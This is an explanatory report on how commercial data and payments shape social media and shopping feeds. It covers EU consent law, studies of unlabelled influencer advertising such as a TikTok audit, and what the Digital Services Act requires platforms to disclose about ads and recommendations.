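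Suppose the camping shop tests two videos as advertisements. One shows a tent in a storm and costs €12 per sale, while the other shows a family putting up a tent and costs €8. The shop will probably make more videos like the second one. It could also post them without paying for placement, or ask creators to make something similar. Creators also get feedback from the views and comments on each of their posts, and brands can ask for those figures before paying for the next one.

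Commercial data can shape organic posts before the recommender system ranks anything. If sales data show that tent videos featuring families sell more tents, more people will make them, and even a feed that used no off-platform data would have more of them to rank. A label on a single post could hardly convey this influence, much of which is simply businesses learning what customers like.

Naidu writes that Facebook also gives integrated partners information from people's interactions with Meta's AI features. A partner could use this information to tailor its own service, but the sharing doesn't show that creators or advertisers can read people's conversations.

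### Consent and purpose under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to collect it only for specified purposes. If a shop tells Anna that it shares her data to measure its advertising, a platform is not automatically entitled to use that data to choose her organic videos. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Even with consent, a company may use only the data it needs.

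The leading case on combining data is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from combining user data from different sources without consent, as the European consumer organisation BEUC recounts in *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026). Meta challenged the decision, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in July 2023.

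Meta had argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with users, who had signed up for a personalised service. The Court held that a contract justifies only those uses of data that are objectively indispensable to the service. It doubted that personalised content met this test, because a social network could offer an equivalent service without it, but left the final assessment to the German court. It also held that Meta's commercial interest did not justify personalised advertising of this kind without users' consent.

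The Court said that users could validly consent despite Meta's dominant position, but they had to be free to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service. Those who refused should get an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. In another case involving Meta (C-446/21), the Court added that a company must limit which types of personal data it uses for targeted advertising and for how long.

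The Digital Markets Act (DMA) turned some of these principles into direct duties for gatekeepers, the very large companies that the European Commission designates under it. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent to use data for online advertising if the data come from third parties that rely on its services. It also needs consent to combine data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from third parties. The rule on combining data isn't limited to advertising, so it would seem to cover combining Anna's tent purchase with her Facebook activity to rank organic posts, even though, as Franck and Peitz point out, the DMA does not regulate the power to recommend as such.

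### The pay-or-consent case

In November 2023, Meta began asking EU users either to consent to personalised advertising or to pay for a version without advertisements. The paid version cost €9.99 a month on a computer and €12.99 on a phone, according to Chambers' legal guide *Information Technology 2026* (2026). Users who wanted to do neither had to leave.

On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that this model breached Article 5(2) and fined Meta €200 million. The model did not offer a less personalised but equivalent service, and it did not let users freely consent to the combination of their data. The decision covers only March to November 2024, from when the DMA's duties became binding until Meta changed its offer (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). Meta appealed in July 2025, arguing that the Court of Justice has endorsed the subscription model in principle. That is a fair reading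 of the Court's remark about a fee in C-252/21, but the DMA separately requires a less personalised alternative.

In November 2024, Meta added free access with "less personalised" advertisements, which it says use 90% less data, and cut the subscription to €5.99 on a computer. The Commission was not satisfied that these changes solved the problem. Barczentewicz notes in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* that the Commission, in its published decision, still thought the breach might be continuing. He criticises the Commission for being willing to ignore the economic harm that enforcement does to gatekeepers.

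In December 2025 Meta committed to changing how it presents the choice. The European Commission welcomed this in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) and promised to gather evidence on how the new model worked. Since January 2026, users who choose the free version must pick between personalised and less personalised ads. BEUC acknowledges some improvement, including the removal of a screen that told people they were "all set" before they reached this second choice. But it objects that the less personalised option still comes after the choice between paying and not paying, and that it brings "ad breaks" that sound unskippable and that using less data does not require. Meta says it complies fully. The Commission does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the new screens are legal.

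Meta (2026) writes in its compliance report that it continues to personalise content other than advertisements whichever option a user picks, which may be the most important detail for recommendation feeds. Someone who pays €5.99 a month will see no formal advertisements but will still get a feed based on predictions about them. To avoid that, they have to choose the feed without profiling under the Digital Services Act. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say platforms should stop collecting data to profile users while that feed is on.

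*A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) describes a dispute over Facebook's 2015 statement that it "is and remains free". On 19 November 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court, proposed that supplying personal data for commercial use can count as payment under EU consumer law. Under her proposal, a company that required such data could not call its service free unless it used the data only to provide the service or meet legal obligations. The judges have yet to decide and need not follow her. Her proposal would give users a more honest description of what they exchange for the service, but it would not tell them which posts their data had moved in their feeds.

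### What outsiders can check

Researchers can often detect a pixel on a website or Meta's code in an app, because both run on the user's device. According to the article on MEXC's site, consumers cannot watch the traffic when one company's server sends data to another's. A website without a pixel may therefore still be reporting its visitors' purchases.

A platform that receives a record from a browser may fail to match it to an account, use it only for advertisements, or give it too little weight to change the feed, so seeing the record leave the browser does not show that it affected recommendations. Researchers could test for an effect by creating 200 pairs of similar accounts in the US and having one account in each pair, chosen at random, visit several online tent shops. If camping posts then made up 6% of recommendations for those accounts and 2% for the others, the visits would be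 the likely cause of the difference.

Such a test would provide weaker evidence about real users. New accounts have no past purchases or broker profiles, and outside data may affect them more strongly than usual because they have almost no history. The test also couldn't explain any single recommendation, because only the platform has the records needed to rerun Anna's feed without the tent.

### Do phones listen to conversations?

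Many people have seen an advertisement for a product after talking about it and suspect that their phone was listening. Meta denies this and says it uses the microphone only when a user has given permission and is actively using a feature that needs it. Meta's own statement can't settle the question, but the coincidences are weak evidence against its denial.

Ordinary tracking can explain many of the advertisements that seem to follow a conversation. Someone who talks about tents has often looked at one online, bought camping gear or joined an outdoor shop's mailing list, and Meta can receive data about any of these without using a microphone. Tracking may also have prompted the conversation, if someone was shown an advertisement or video about tents, mentioned tents to a friend and noticed only the next advertisement.

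Chance accounts for more of these coincidences than people might expect. Suppose someone sees 100 advertisements and mentions ten products in a day, all drawn at random from 2,000 products. Each advertisement has a 0.5% chance of matching something they mentioned, which gives an average of one match every two days without any tracking. People can easily forget the hundreds of advertisements that match nothing.

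Secret listening would also be a risky way to get the information. The phone would have to record or transcribe speech and send data from it, and researchers can examine an app's code and behaviour on a phone, but can't examine a connection between two companies' servers in the same way. None of this proves that no app has ever listened. A fair test would pick unusual products at random, have people discuss half of them near their phones without searching for any of them, and compare how often ads for each half appeared.

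What people say aloud to Meta's assistant influences their feed. Someone who asks it about tents gives Meta that information directly, and since December 2025 Meta's stated policy in most regions has been to use such conversations to choose both posts and advertisements.

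## How much commercial content in feeds goes unlabelled?

Platforms label formal advertisements automatically, so most unlabelled commercial content comes from creators and brands. When a brand pays a creator to praise a face serum, the platform's label usually appears only if the creator switches it on. Most studies of such posts have found that the majority carry no adequate label, and in some studies the share exceeds 90%. These figures are estimates because researchers can rarely see the payments.

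The most direct evidence about a recommendation feed comes from *The DSA's Blind Spot* by Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), an audit of what TikTok's For You feed showed to simulated users. Other researchers have mostly collected posts from influencers' accounts or from searches.

### How the TikTok audit worked

The researchers ran automated accounts in pairs, one for an invented minor aged 16 or 17 and one for an invented adult aged 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and interest and used TikTok at the same time through internet connections in Germany, so age was the main difference between them. TikTok could tell their ages only from the dates of birth given at registration.

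The four pairs had interests in beauty, fitness, gaming and politics. The researchers later dropped the politics pair because its feeds had filled up with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the software and the human checkers to classify.

Each account spent a day signalling its interest to TikTok. The beauty accounts, for example, searched for terms such as "skincare", then watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. In December 2025, the accounts scrolled the For You feed for an hour a day over ten days. A language model checked whether each video's description matched the account's interest. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest. The researchers recorded every video, including those skipped.

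A second model then sorted the videos into four groups, using three still frames from each. Formal advertisements carried TikTok's "Sponsored" or "Ad" label. Disclosed creator and brand content carried a "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content" label, which the person posting has to switch on. Undisclosed content had none of these labels but showed signs of selling, such as a discount code, a price or an endorsement. The model classed everything else as non-commercial.

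| Account | Videos | Formal advertisements | Labelled creator and brand content | Unlabelled creator and brand content | Share of creator and brand content labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 651 | 21 | 8 | 140 | 5.4% |
| Beauty, adult | 1,088 | 6 | 8 | 232 | 3.3% |
| Fitness, minor | 876 | 0 | 1 | 44 | 2.2% |
| Fitness, adult | 2,341 | 301 | 10 | 223 | 4.3% |
| Gaming, minor | 868 | 7 | 5 | 39 | 11.4% |
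| Gaming, adult | 1,271 | 208 | 20 | 73 | 21.5% |
| All six | 7,095 | 543 | 52 | 751 | 6.5% |

The model classified 1,346 of the 7,095 videos (19%) as commercial, and 751 of those (55.8%) were unlabelled. The unlabelled share rises to 94% when formal advertisements, which all carry a label, are excluded, leaving only creator and brand content.

About 10% of the videos in users' feeds were unlabelled promotions. The share was more than 20% for the 16-year-old interested in beauty and about 5% for the other two minors.

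### How closely the promotions matched users' interests

Solarova and colleagues also tested whether TikTok chose commercial videos to suit each user. They measured this with a "profiling effect", which compares the commercial videos shown to an account with those shown to accounts in the same age group that had different interests.

The beauty minor received 148 pieces of creator and brand content, labelled or not, and 136 of them (91.89%) were about beauty. The fitness and gaming minors received 89 between them, and 5 (5.62%) were about beauty. The profiling effect is the difference between these shares, 86 percentage points. The fitness and gaming minors serve as the baseline because some beauty promotions would presumably reach any teenager.

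The effects for creator and brand content ranged from 84 to 93 points for the three minors. The effects for adults' formal advertisements ranged from 10 to 16 points, though the 16 comes from only six advertisements. EU law bans platforms from using profiling to show advertisements to minors, but the ban covers only advertisements that someone pays the platform to show. The researchers conclude that minors still receive highly targeted commercial content through videos outside the ban.

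Comparing minors' creator content with adults' formal advertisements varies both the user's age and the type of content. The audit's figures for adults' creator and brand content are much closer to the minors'. The effect was 60 points for the beauty adult, 67 for the fitness adult and 87 for the gaming adult, who was only 6 points below the gaming minor. Most of the gap therefore comes from the type of content.

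This is roughly as expected, since TikTok's recommender system selects a creator's serum video much as it selects any other organic item. A formal advertisement also needs a bidder, and many advertisers sell things unrelated to beauty, fitness or gaming. More than half of the adults' 515 formal advertisements were about other topics.

The effects also don't show that TikTok favours commercial videos. If 92% of all videos in the beauty minor's feed were about beauty, a recommender system that ignored whether videos were commercial would produce the same match for promotions. Testing this would require knowing what share of the non-commercial videos matched her interest, but the researchers recorded topics only for the commercial ones.

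The accounts' activity also pushed their feeds to match their interests closely. For ten days, they liked and bookmarked every matching video, including the promotions, and skipped everything else. Real teenagers have several interests and like far fewer of the videos they watch, so their feeds would probably match less closely. The researchers acknowledge the single interests and new accounts as limitations.

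The exposure can still be harmful. A girl who likes make-up videos may receive many unlabelled promotions for make-up even if TikTok does not favour them. The audit supports that conclusion much better than it supports any claim about TikTok's motives.

### Formal advertisements shown to minors

Solarova and colleagues found no evidence that TikTok used profiling to target minors with formal advertisements, and concluded that it complied with the ban on doing so. But the three minors in the study saw only 28 formal advertisements. The minor interested in beauty received 21, only one of them about beauty, and the minor interested in fitness received none.

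The gaming minor's results fit the conclusion poorly. Three of her seven formal advertisements were about gaming, compared with 2 of the 21 shown to the other minors. This difference of 33 percentage points is twice the largest effect for any adult's formal advertisements, and it is statistically significant by the researchers' own test. They reasonably reply that the numbers are too small to rely on. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better than theirs, gives a probability of about 8% that chance alone would produce a gap this large. But if her seven advertisements are too few to show profiling, the total of 28 shown to all the minors is also too small to rule it out.

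Formal advertisements made up 1.2% of the minors' videos and 11% of the adults', which is better evidence of restraint. Even here beauty was an exception, since the minor received more of these advertisements than the adult.

The Vienna Chamber of Labour commissioned *#NoAds?*, a 2025 study of TikTok by the Austrian Institute for Applied Telecommunications (ÖIAT). The study describes missing or inadequate labels on commercial content as common practice on the platform. Solarova and colleagues cite it as quantitative support for their own finding that creators rarely use TikTok's disclosure tools. The study also notes that advertisers can leave the target group undefined or select interests that minors share, so they may reach minors without targeting them directly.

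### Judging payment from appearances

A more basic problem with the audit is that nobody checked whether anyone had paid for the posts. The model looked for brand names, prices, discount codes and endorsements, so it could easily count a teenager's praise for a serum she bought herself as an undisclosed advertisement.

Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and the model's category matched their judgements in 90.3% and 88.5% of cases. The model could therefore recognise what looked like advertising to a trained person, but the researchers were judging from the same kinds of signs, so the match doesn't show that anyone had paid.

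Mistakes of this kind would also inflate the profiling effect. If the model classified some ordinary make-up tutorials as promotions, nearly all of those tutorials would be in the beauty accounts' feeds and would count as promotions that matched the user's interest.

The model could also miss advertising, for instance when a creator mentions a sponsor only in speech. It classed 5,749 videos as non-commercial. If 5% of those were promotions, the number of unlabelled promotions would rise from 751 to about 1,040.

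In this audit, "unlabelled" means without TikTok's own label, so an unlabelled video may still carry another notice. When the researchers looked at about 50 videos by 15 influencers before the main audit, they found that some influencers with hundreds of thousands of followers had written only a hashtag such as "ad" or "Werbung" (German for advertising). The model was told to treat such videos as undisclosed. The unlabelled group also includes brands promoting their own products on their own accounts, where the account name may make the commercial interest fairly obvious.

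### Finding hidden advertising by its wording

*How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) uses the wording of Twitter posts to detect sponsorship. The dataset contains more than 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands with large followings. Only 773,393 of the posts carried a disclosure such as "#ad" or "#sponsored".

To find hidden advertising among undisclosed posts, the researchers trained a program to distinguish advertising from ordinary posts. They used disclosed posts as examples of advertising, assuming that hidden advertisements use similar words. Their examples of ordinary posts were undisclosed ones that contained a common casual phrase, such as "laugh out loud", and none of the phrases most typical of disclosed advertising, such as "available via". They deleted these phrases before training so that the program had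 to learn from other words.

The program classed 24% of the remaining posts as sponsored, but it made errors in both directions. In tests it correctly flagged 89.2% of advertisements and wrongly flagged 8.2% of ordinary posts. If *s* is the true share of advertisements, then:

0.24 = 0.892 × *s* + 0.082 × (1 − *s*)

This puts *s* at just under 20%. After adding back the ordinary posts they had used as examples, the researchers estimated that 18.8% of all undisclosed posts were advertisements. That is about 19 million undisclosed advertisements, compared with fewer than 0.8 million disclosed ones, so 96% of the advertising was undisclosed.

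The correction depends heavily on the 8.2% error rate. That figure comes from posts the researchers picked for their casual language, and the program may make more mistakes with ordinary customers' posts about a sale or a new phone. If it wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary posts, the same calculation would give an undisclosed share of advertising of 88%, and at 24% the result would be zero.

To address this bias, Ershov and colleagues trained a second version that was deliberately less likely to call a post an advertisement, and its estimate of the undisclosed share of advertising was still 82%. Posts without a disclosure outnumber posts with one by about 130 to 1, so the share reaches 82% even if only 3.4% of the posts without a disclosure are advertisements. It seems safe to say that most of the advertising in this sample was undisclosed, but the 96% figure is much less certain.

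The researchers also showed Twitter users real disclosed advertisements with the hashtags removed, and 34% of the users failed to recognise them as sponsored. Untrained people are therefore an unreliable check on a program of this kind.

The researchers found that the average brand's undisclosed share fell only from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021, even though US regulators issued clearer guidance and sent more warnings during the period. Old Twitter data can't show how creators behave on TikTok or Instagram now, but they suggest that guidance with little enforcement changed few brands' habits.

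### Links that pay a commission

Affiliate links are customised web addresses that earn the creator a commission when someone buys through them, so they are stronger evidence of a commercial interest than wording is. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, searched for these links in about 500,000 YouTube videos and 2.1 million posts on the image-sharing site Pinterest.

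To get a random sample of YouTube videos, the researchers generated the first five characters of a video's identifier at random and collected the videos that matched. This avoided relying on search terms or on YouTube's recommendations, which tend to lead to popular videos.

Only about 10% of the content with affiliate links carried any disclosure. The FTC recommends explaining that the creator earns money from purchases, but such explanations appeared with 1.82% of the YouTube videos and 2.43% of the Pinterest posts.

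Affiliate links are visible, so nobody had to guess from the tone of a video whether the creator stood to gain. But the method misses flat fees and free products, which leave no such link. An affiliate link also doesn't mean that a brand asked for praise, and some creators may add links to things they already like.

### Inspections by regulators and consumer groups

Regulators usually have people inspect the posts. In November 2023, consumer authorities from 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked 576 influencers. The European Commission, which coordinated the exercise, reports that 558 of them published commercial content but only 112 of those, or 20%, systematically disclosed it. This figure doesn't show what share of posts were labelled, because an influencer who labelled nine out of ten advertisements would still not count as disclosing systematically.

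Some influencers used their own wording instead of the platform's label. Of these terms, "collaboration" was used by 16% and "partnership" by 15%, while 11% simply thanked the brand, according to ICPEN's press release on the exercise, *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*. The authorities marked 358 influencers for further investigation. The German Environment Agency, one of the participating authorities, cautions in its press release *Social Media* that the exercise did not represent the whole influencer industry.

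The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) checked posts on Instagram and TikTok in 2024. Burroughs reports in *ASA publishes its latest influencer disclosure report* that about 57% of the influencer advertisements met the disclosure rules and a further 9% made some attempt to disclose. This is one of the best results in any study. In 2021, 65% of advertisements on 122 Instagram accounts lacked clear disclosure, according to the ASA's *Influencer ad disclosure report*. Disclosure appears to have improved since then, although the two checks covered different accounts and only the later one included TikTok.

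For its *Travel Influencer Disclosure Snapshot Report* (2026), the ASA examined 531 posts from November 2025 and judged 276 to be travel advertisements. Only 20% of these had adequate labels, while 11% had inadequate ones such as "gifted" or "hosted", and 69% had none. The ASA chose travel because influencers in that sector did badly in 2024, so the drop from 57% to 20% doesn't mean that disclosure fell as sharply overall.

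European consumer groups also chose to study sectors that worried them. BEUC's *Food and fast fashion influencers* covers about 650 posts from 12 countries between March and September 2025, and reports that 67% of the food posts did not disclose a partnership with the brand.

### Why the rates differ

The main estimates measure different things:

| Source | Rate without adequate disclosure | Out of | Evidence of a commercial interest |
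|---|---|---|---|
| Solarova and colleagues | 94% | Creator and brand videos shown to six TikTok accounts | Visible signs of selling |
| Ershov and colleagues | 96%, or 82% on cautious assumptions | Sponsored Twitter posts mentioning 268 brands | Wording |
| Mathur and colleagues | About 90% | YouTube and Pinterest content with affiliate links | A link that pays commission |
| European Commission | 80% | Influencers who posted commercial content | Inspection by authorities |
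| Burroughs, on the ASA's 2024 check | About 43% | Influencer advertisements on Instagram and TikTok | Software, then expert review of a sample |
| ASA, on travel | 80% | Travel advertisements on Instagram and TikTok | Software and assessment of each post |

The definition of disclosure also varies. A TikTok video with "#ad" in its caption but no platform label counts as undisclosed in the TikTok audit, whereas Ershov and colleagues count a Twitter post with the same hashtag as disclosed. The ASA considers "Ad" the clearest label an influencer can use, but also requires it to be prominent.

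Rules and enforcement probably matter too. Ershov and colleagues cite earlier research on Instagram that found that a small sample of US influencers did not disclose 88% of their sponsored posts, compared with 40% to 60% for influencers in Germany, which had strict rules. The methods differed, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

A separate measure is the share of unlabelled posts that are advertisements. Ershov and colleagues put this share at 18.8% for Twitter. *Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram* (2020) reports a similar figure, 17.7%, for nearly 20,000 influencer posts that did not declare a sponsor. In the TikTok audit, 751 of the 6,500 unlabelled videos (11.6%) were promotions.

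These figures seem much less alarming than 94% or 96%, although for TikTok and Twitter they come from the same data. Most unlabelled posts are not advertisements, even where creators leave most of their advertisements unlabelled. An unlabelled post in a feed full of friends' photographs is presumably even less likely to be an advertisement, since the Twitter sample contained only posts that mentioned a large brand and the Instagram sample only posts by influencers.

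The unlabelled share of advertisements posted can also differ from the unlabelled share of advertisements people see. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) found that undisclosed advertisements drew more engagement than disclosed ones in Germany and the US, though less in Brazil. Recommender systems often spread posts that draw more engagement. If creators published equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled advertisements but the feed showed each unlabelled one three times as often, 75% of the advertisements users saw would be unlabelled. The TikTok audit avoids this problem by counting videos as they appear in the feed, but it covers only six accounts.

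A more reliable estimate would need records of who paid whom. Researchers could then take a random sample of paid posts and check how many were labelled and how often the feed showed them. Ershov and colleagues point out that only a regulator's investigation could produce such data, and that none exist because enforcement is weak.

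## What must platforms disclose under the EU's Digital Services Act?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, contains the EU's main rules on what platforms must tell people about their feeds. It has applied in full since February 2024. Platforms must label advertisements, give creators a way to mark commercial posts, and explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer recommendations without profiling and keep a public archive of advertisements. How much a user learns about an item depends largely on whether it counts as an advertisement, which the DSA defines narrowly.

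### Which platforms the rules cover

The DSA applies to services offered in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and makes it public. Businesses count as users, so the definition covers a marketplace that hosts outside sellers' offers as well as a social network. It does not seem to cover a shop that lists only its own stock, because no user asked the shop to store anything. It is less clear whether it covers a music service that licenses its catalogue from record companies.

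Small companies are exempt from Articles 26 and 27, which contain the rules on labels, creators' declarations and ranking criteria. A small company has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, according to CRC's *exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, a page from Bulgaria's communications regulator. A shopping app with 40 employees and a turnover of €8 million would therefore not have to explain under the DSA that it ranks sellers by commission, even if it had two million users. Consumer law would still apply. Under Article 19, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Exclusion for micro and small enterprises*, a company that outgrows the limits keeps the exemption for another 12 months.

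Articles 38 and 39 apply only to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large. These platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They can't use the small-company exemption, however few people they employ.

### What users should see

Article 26(1) requires platforms to show that each advertisement is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, and who paid for it if that was someone else. They must also explain the main parameters used to choose who sees it and, where possible, how to change them. A user shown the advertisement for trainers should see a prominent label and the shoe company's name, plus the retailer's name if a retailer paid. A tap should then bring up something like "You are seeing this because you live in Lyon and watch running videos".

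Users must be able to reach this explanation directly from the advertisement. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, compared this duty with ordinary privacy notices. A company can put a privacy notice in a separate policy, but must provide it when it collects the data. The EDPB (2025) pointed out that the explanation on an advertisement may come only after the platform has used the data. The board also noted that Article 26 does not specifically require platforms to reveal whether they used profiling, although data protection law sometimes does. The DSA's recitals, which guide its interpretation, call for an explanation of the main profiling criteria.

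Article 26(3) bans advertisements chosen by profiling people with sensitive data, such as data about their health or religion. The EDPB gives the example of a company that infers someone's religion from visits to places of worship and uses it to choose an advertisement. The ban applies no matter who did the profiling, even if the person consented. But like the ban on profiling minors for advertising, it covers only advertisements. If a platform recommends a video about runner's knee because a pharmacy shared data about the user's purchase, and nobody paid to promote the video, Article 26(3) does not apply, though data protection law restricts the use of health data.

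Article 26(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Advertising on online platforms*, covers creators' posts. The platform must give users a tool for declaring that a post contains commercial communications, which means anything designed to promote a company's goods, services or image, whether or not the platform earns anything from it. Once a creator declares a post, the platform must mark it clearly for everyone who sees it. For example, if a presenter declares her video about a face serum, the video should get a label such as "Paid partnership". Unlike Article 26(1), this rule does not expressly require the label to name the brand.

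The presenter's duty to disclose comes from consumer law, and the DSA doesn't oblige her to use the tool. Article 8 also rules out any general obligation on platforms to look for posts like hers. An undeclared promotion that breaches consumer law may still count as illegal content, which users can report. The platform risks liability if it ignores a report that makes the breach clear without detailed legal examination. Few viewers could write such a report, because they would need evidence that someone had paid her.

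Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must explain why they suggest certain items, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A video app might write that it relies mainly on what people watch to the end, because this predicts what they will enjoy. If a platform offers several ways to order the feed, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself.

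If a platform offers only one way to order the feed, users have nothing to switch to. Reviglio and Fabbri, in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, doubt that smaller platforms will voluntarily do the extra work of offering more options. But Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems.

Finally, Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements. Each entry must remain until a year after the advertisement last appeared. It must show the advertisement, on whose behalf it ran, who paid for it, when it ran, which groups it targeted or excluded, and how many people it reached. Article 39 does not require platforms to disclose the price.

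The archive must also contain creators' posts declared under Article 26(2), so a researcher should be able to find the serum video there if the presenter declared it, but probably not otherwise. If creators declared posts as rarely as the TikTok audit found, the archive would omit more than nine in ten creator and brand promotions.

### Four cases and one definition

Article 3(r) defines an advertisement as information that is designed to promote someone's message and that a platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". The message need not be commercial, so a charity's paid appeal counts, but someone must pay the platform specifically to promote the information.

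The trainers qualify because their maker bought the slot. A post that a shop pays to boost also qualifies while the boost lasts. Later appearances probably fall outside the definition because the shop is no longer paying the platform to show the post, even if likes gained during the boost still help it rank.

The serum video normally falls outside the definition because the brand pays the presenter and the platform gets nothing. This changes if the brand also pays the platform to boost the video. The position is less clear when the platform takes a share of the presenter's fee. For example, the brand might pay €1,000 through the platform's service for hiring creators, with the platform keeping €100. If the €100 covers introductions and handling the payment, it is hardly a payment for promotion. If the price includes a guaranteed number of views, the €100 looks much more like one.

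Under the DSA, a listing is an advertisement only if the platform is paid "specifically for promoting that information", and a higher commission may or may not meet this test. If a seller pays a 15% commission instead of the usual 5% on a €100 rice cooker, the platform receives an extra €10. If the seller accepted the higher rate to join a programme that promises more visibility, the extra €10 seems to be only for promotion. But the seller pays only when someone buys, and the commission also covers services such as handling the order. The higher rate may also apply to everything the seller lists, not just the rice cooker.

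The definition doesn't settle which of these arguments is right, and the answer may depend on how the scheme works. A temporary boost for a particular hotel room on particular nights looks much like an advertisement, while a permanent partner programme is less clear. The case for calling it an advertisement is weakest when the platform ranks products by expected income, since a seller who pays 15% may never have agreed to buy visibility. The definition depends on what the payment was for, not on its effect on the feed, even though users may be equally misled in all three situations.

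When a platform promotes its own phone charger, the promotion is normally not an advertisement, because nobody pays the platform for it. The same goes for videos that TikTok employees "heated" without payment. The position is less clear when the platform's brand belongs to a separate subsidiary that pays for a sponsored slot. The subsidiary is a different legal person, so its payment could count as remuneration even though the money stays within the group. If the shop and the brand belong to the same legal person, it is hard to identify any payment between them.

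| Case | Advertisement under Article 3(r)? | Notice on the item | Public archive, if the platform is very large | Explanation of organic ranking under Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of trainers buys a slot | Yes | Label, advertiser, payer and targeting | Yes | Not relevant to the bought slot |
| Brand pays a presenter to praise a serum | Usually no | Commercial label if she declares it | Only if she declares it | The system's usual criteria, which need not mention her fee |
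| Seller of a rice cooker pays more commission for visibility | Uncertain | Full advertising label if yes; none required by the DSA if no | Only if it is an advertisement | Commission, if it is among the most significant criteria |
| Platform promotes its own charger | Usually no | None required by the DSA | Usually no | Ownership, if it is among the most significant criteria |

If the cooker counts as an advertisement, the platform must tell every user who sees it that someone paid and who it was. If it doesn't, the DSA requires at most an explanation in the terms and conditions, which few people read.

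### Whether the terms must mention payment

Article 27 contains no reference to money, so it is open to argument whether a platform must disclose that payment affects its organic ranking.

One argument is that a platform must disclose that payment affects ranking whenever payment is among the most significant criteria. Article 27 makes no exception for commercial criteria, and according to the recitals, users should understand how the platform prioritises information for them. The Danish audit of a travel site estimated that paid boosts could lift an average big-city hotel by hundreds of places. A site with boosts of that size could hardly claim to have explained why a hotel appeared near the top if it listed only clicks and review scores.

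A platform could reply that when EU lawmakers want payment disclosed, they say so. EU consumer law expressly bans hidden payment for higher places in search results, while Article 27 uses the general word "parameters". The DSA's recitals list profiling and online behaviour as things to mention where they affect the ranking, but don't include payment. A platform might therefore argue that a phrase such as "relevance, popularity and commercial considerations" covers commission well enough. *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, also reads the duty fairly narrowly, saying that platforms need not list every parameter or reveal each one's weight.

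But Article 27 also requires plain language and reasons for each criterion's relative importance. "Commercial considerations" could mean commission, stock levels or delivery costs, so a user could easily miss that sellers can pay to rank higher. Leaving payment out altogether seems hard to defend if it is a major factor. It is less clear whether vague wording is enough, and Reviglio and Fabbri saw no sign in 2024 that the Commission was preparing guidelines on Articles 27 and 38.

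A platform could also dispute that payment is significant. If a shop ranks 1,000 rice cookers, the predicted chance of a purchase may account for almost the entire order, but if the best ten cookers have nearly equal chances, commission can decide which of them comes first. Commission then has little effect on the list as a whole but decides almost everything in the top four or five places, where most users look. Article 27 concerns the criteria that determine what the platform suggests to the user, so it makes more sense to measure significance at the top of the list, although the text does not prescribe a method.

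Payment might also influence recommendations without the platform having a parameter called "payment". A model trained to maximise income may have learned to favour sellers who pay more, or the platform may include only paying sellers in the pool of candidates. A description of only the final ranking formula would omit both effects.

A shop that interprets its Article 27 duty generously might write, "Sellers who pay more commission appear higher. Commission matters less than how often people buy a product, and we count it because it pays for our service." This is probably as much as Article 27 could require, and it is more useful than a reference to commercial considerations. But a user looking at a rice cooker still can't tell whether commission raised its position. If the shop later changed the role of commission, Article 14 would require it to tell users about any significant change to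 its terms, but not to mark the affected items.

Reviglio and Fabbri also suggest how platforms could go beyond minimal compliance, mainly through tags that show users' inferred interests, better ways to give feedback, a setting for the share of personalised items, and several separate feeds for one person. These would give users more control over how a platform interprets their tastes, but none would let them reduce the influence of commission.

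### Switching off profiling does not switch off payment

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a recommendation option that is not based on profiling, but they can still rank items in that option by payment. Ranking by a seller's commission is not profiling because it does not use data about the user.

Suppose Anna, who recently bought a tent, opens a shopping feed with three products, one of which is a rice cooker. The shop scores each product by how well it matches her interests if profiling is on, and by its popularity among all customers if profiling is off. Either way, the shop adds three points to the rice cooker's score because its seller pays more commission.

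| Product | Match with Anna's interests | General popularity | Points for commission | Total with profiling | Total without profiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping stove | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Kettle | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Rice cooker | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

With profiling on, the camping stove comes first and the cooker second. When Anna switches profiling off, she removes the information that kept the stove on top but not the cooker's bonus, so the cooker moves up to first place. Without that bonus, the kettle would have come first.

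The EDPB's draft gives a list of bestsellers as an example of a recommendation that uses no personal data. A shop's list ordered entirely by commission would use none either, so it would seem to satisfy Article 38. The shop would still have to describe that ordering under Article 27.

Article 38 is more useful against the influence of off-platform data. If a feed shows Anna camping videos because a shop reported her tent, the option without profiling should stop that. She might still see some if they are popular with everyone.

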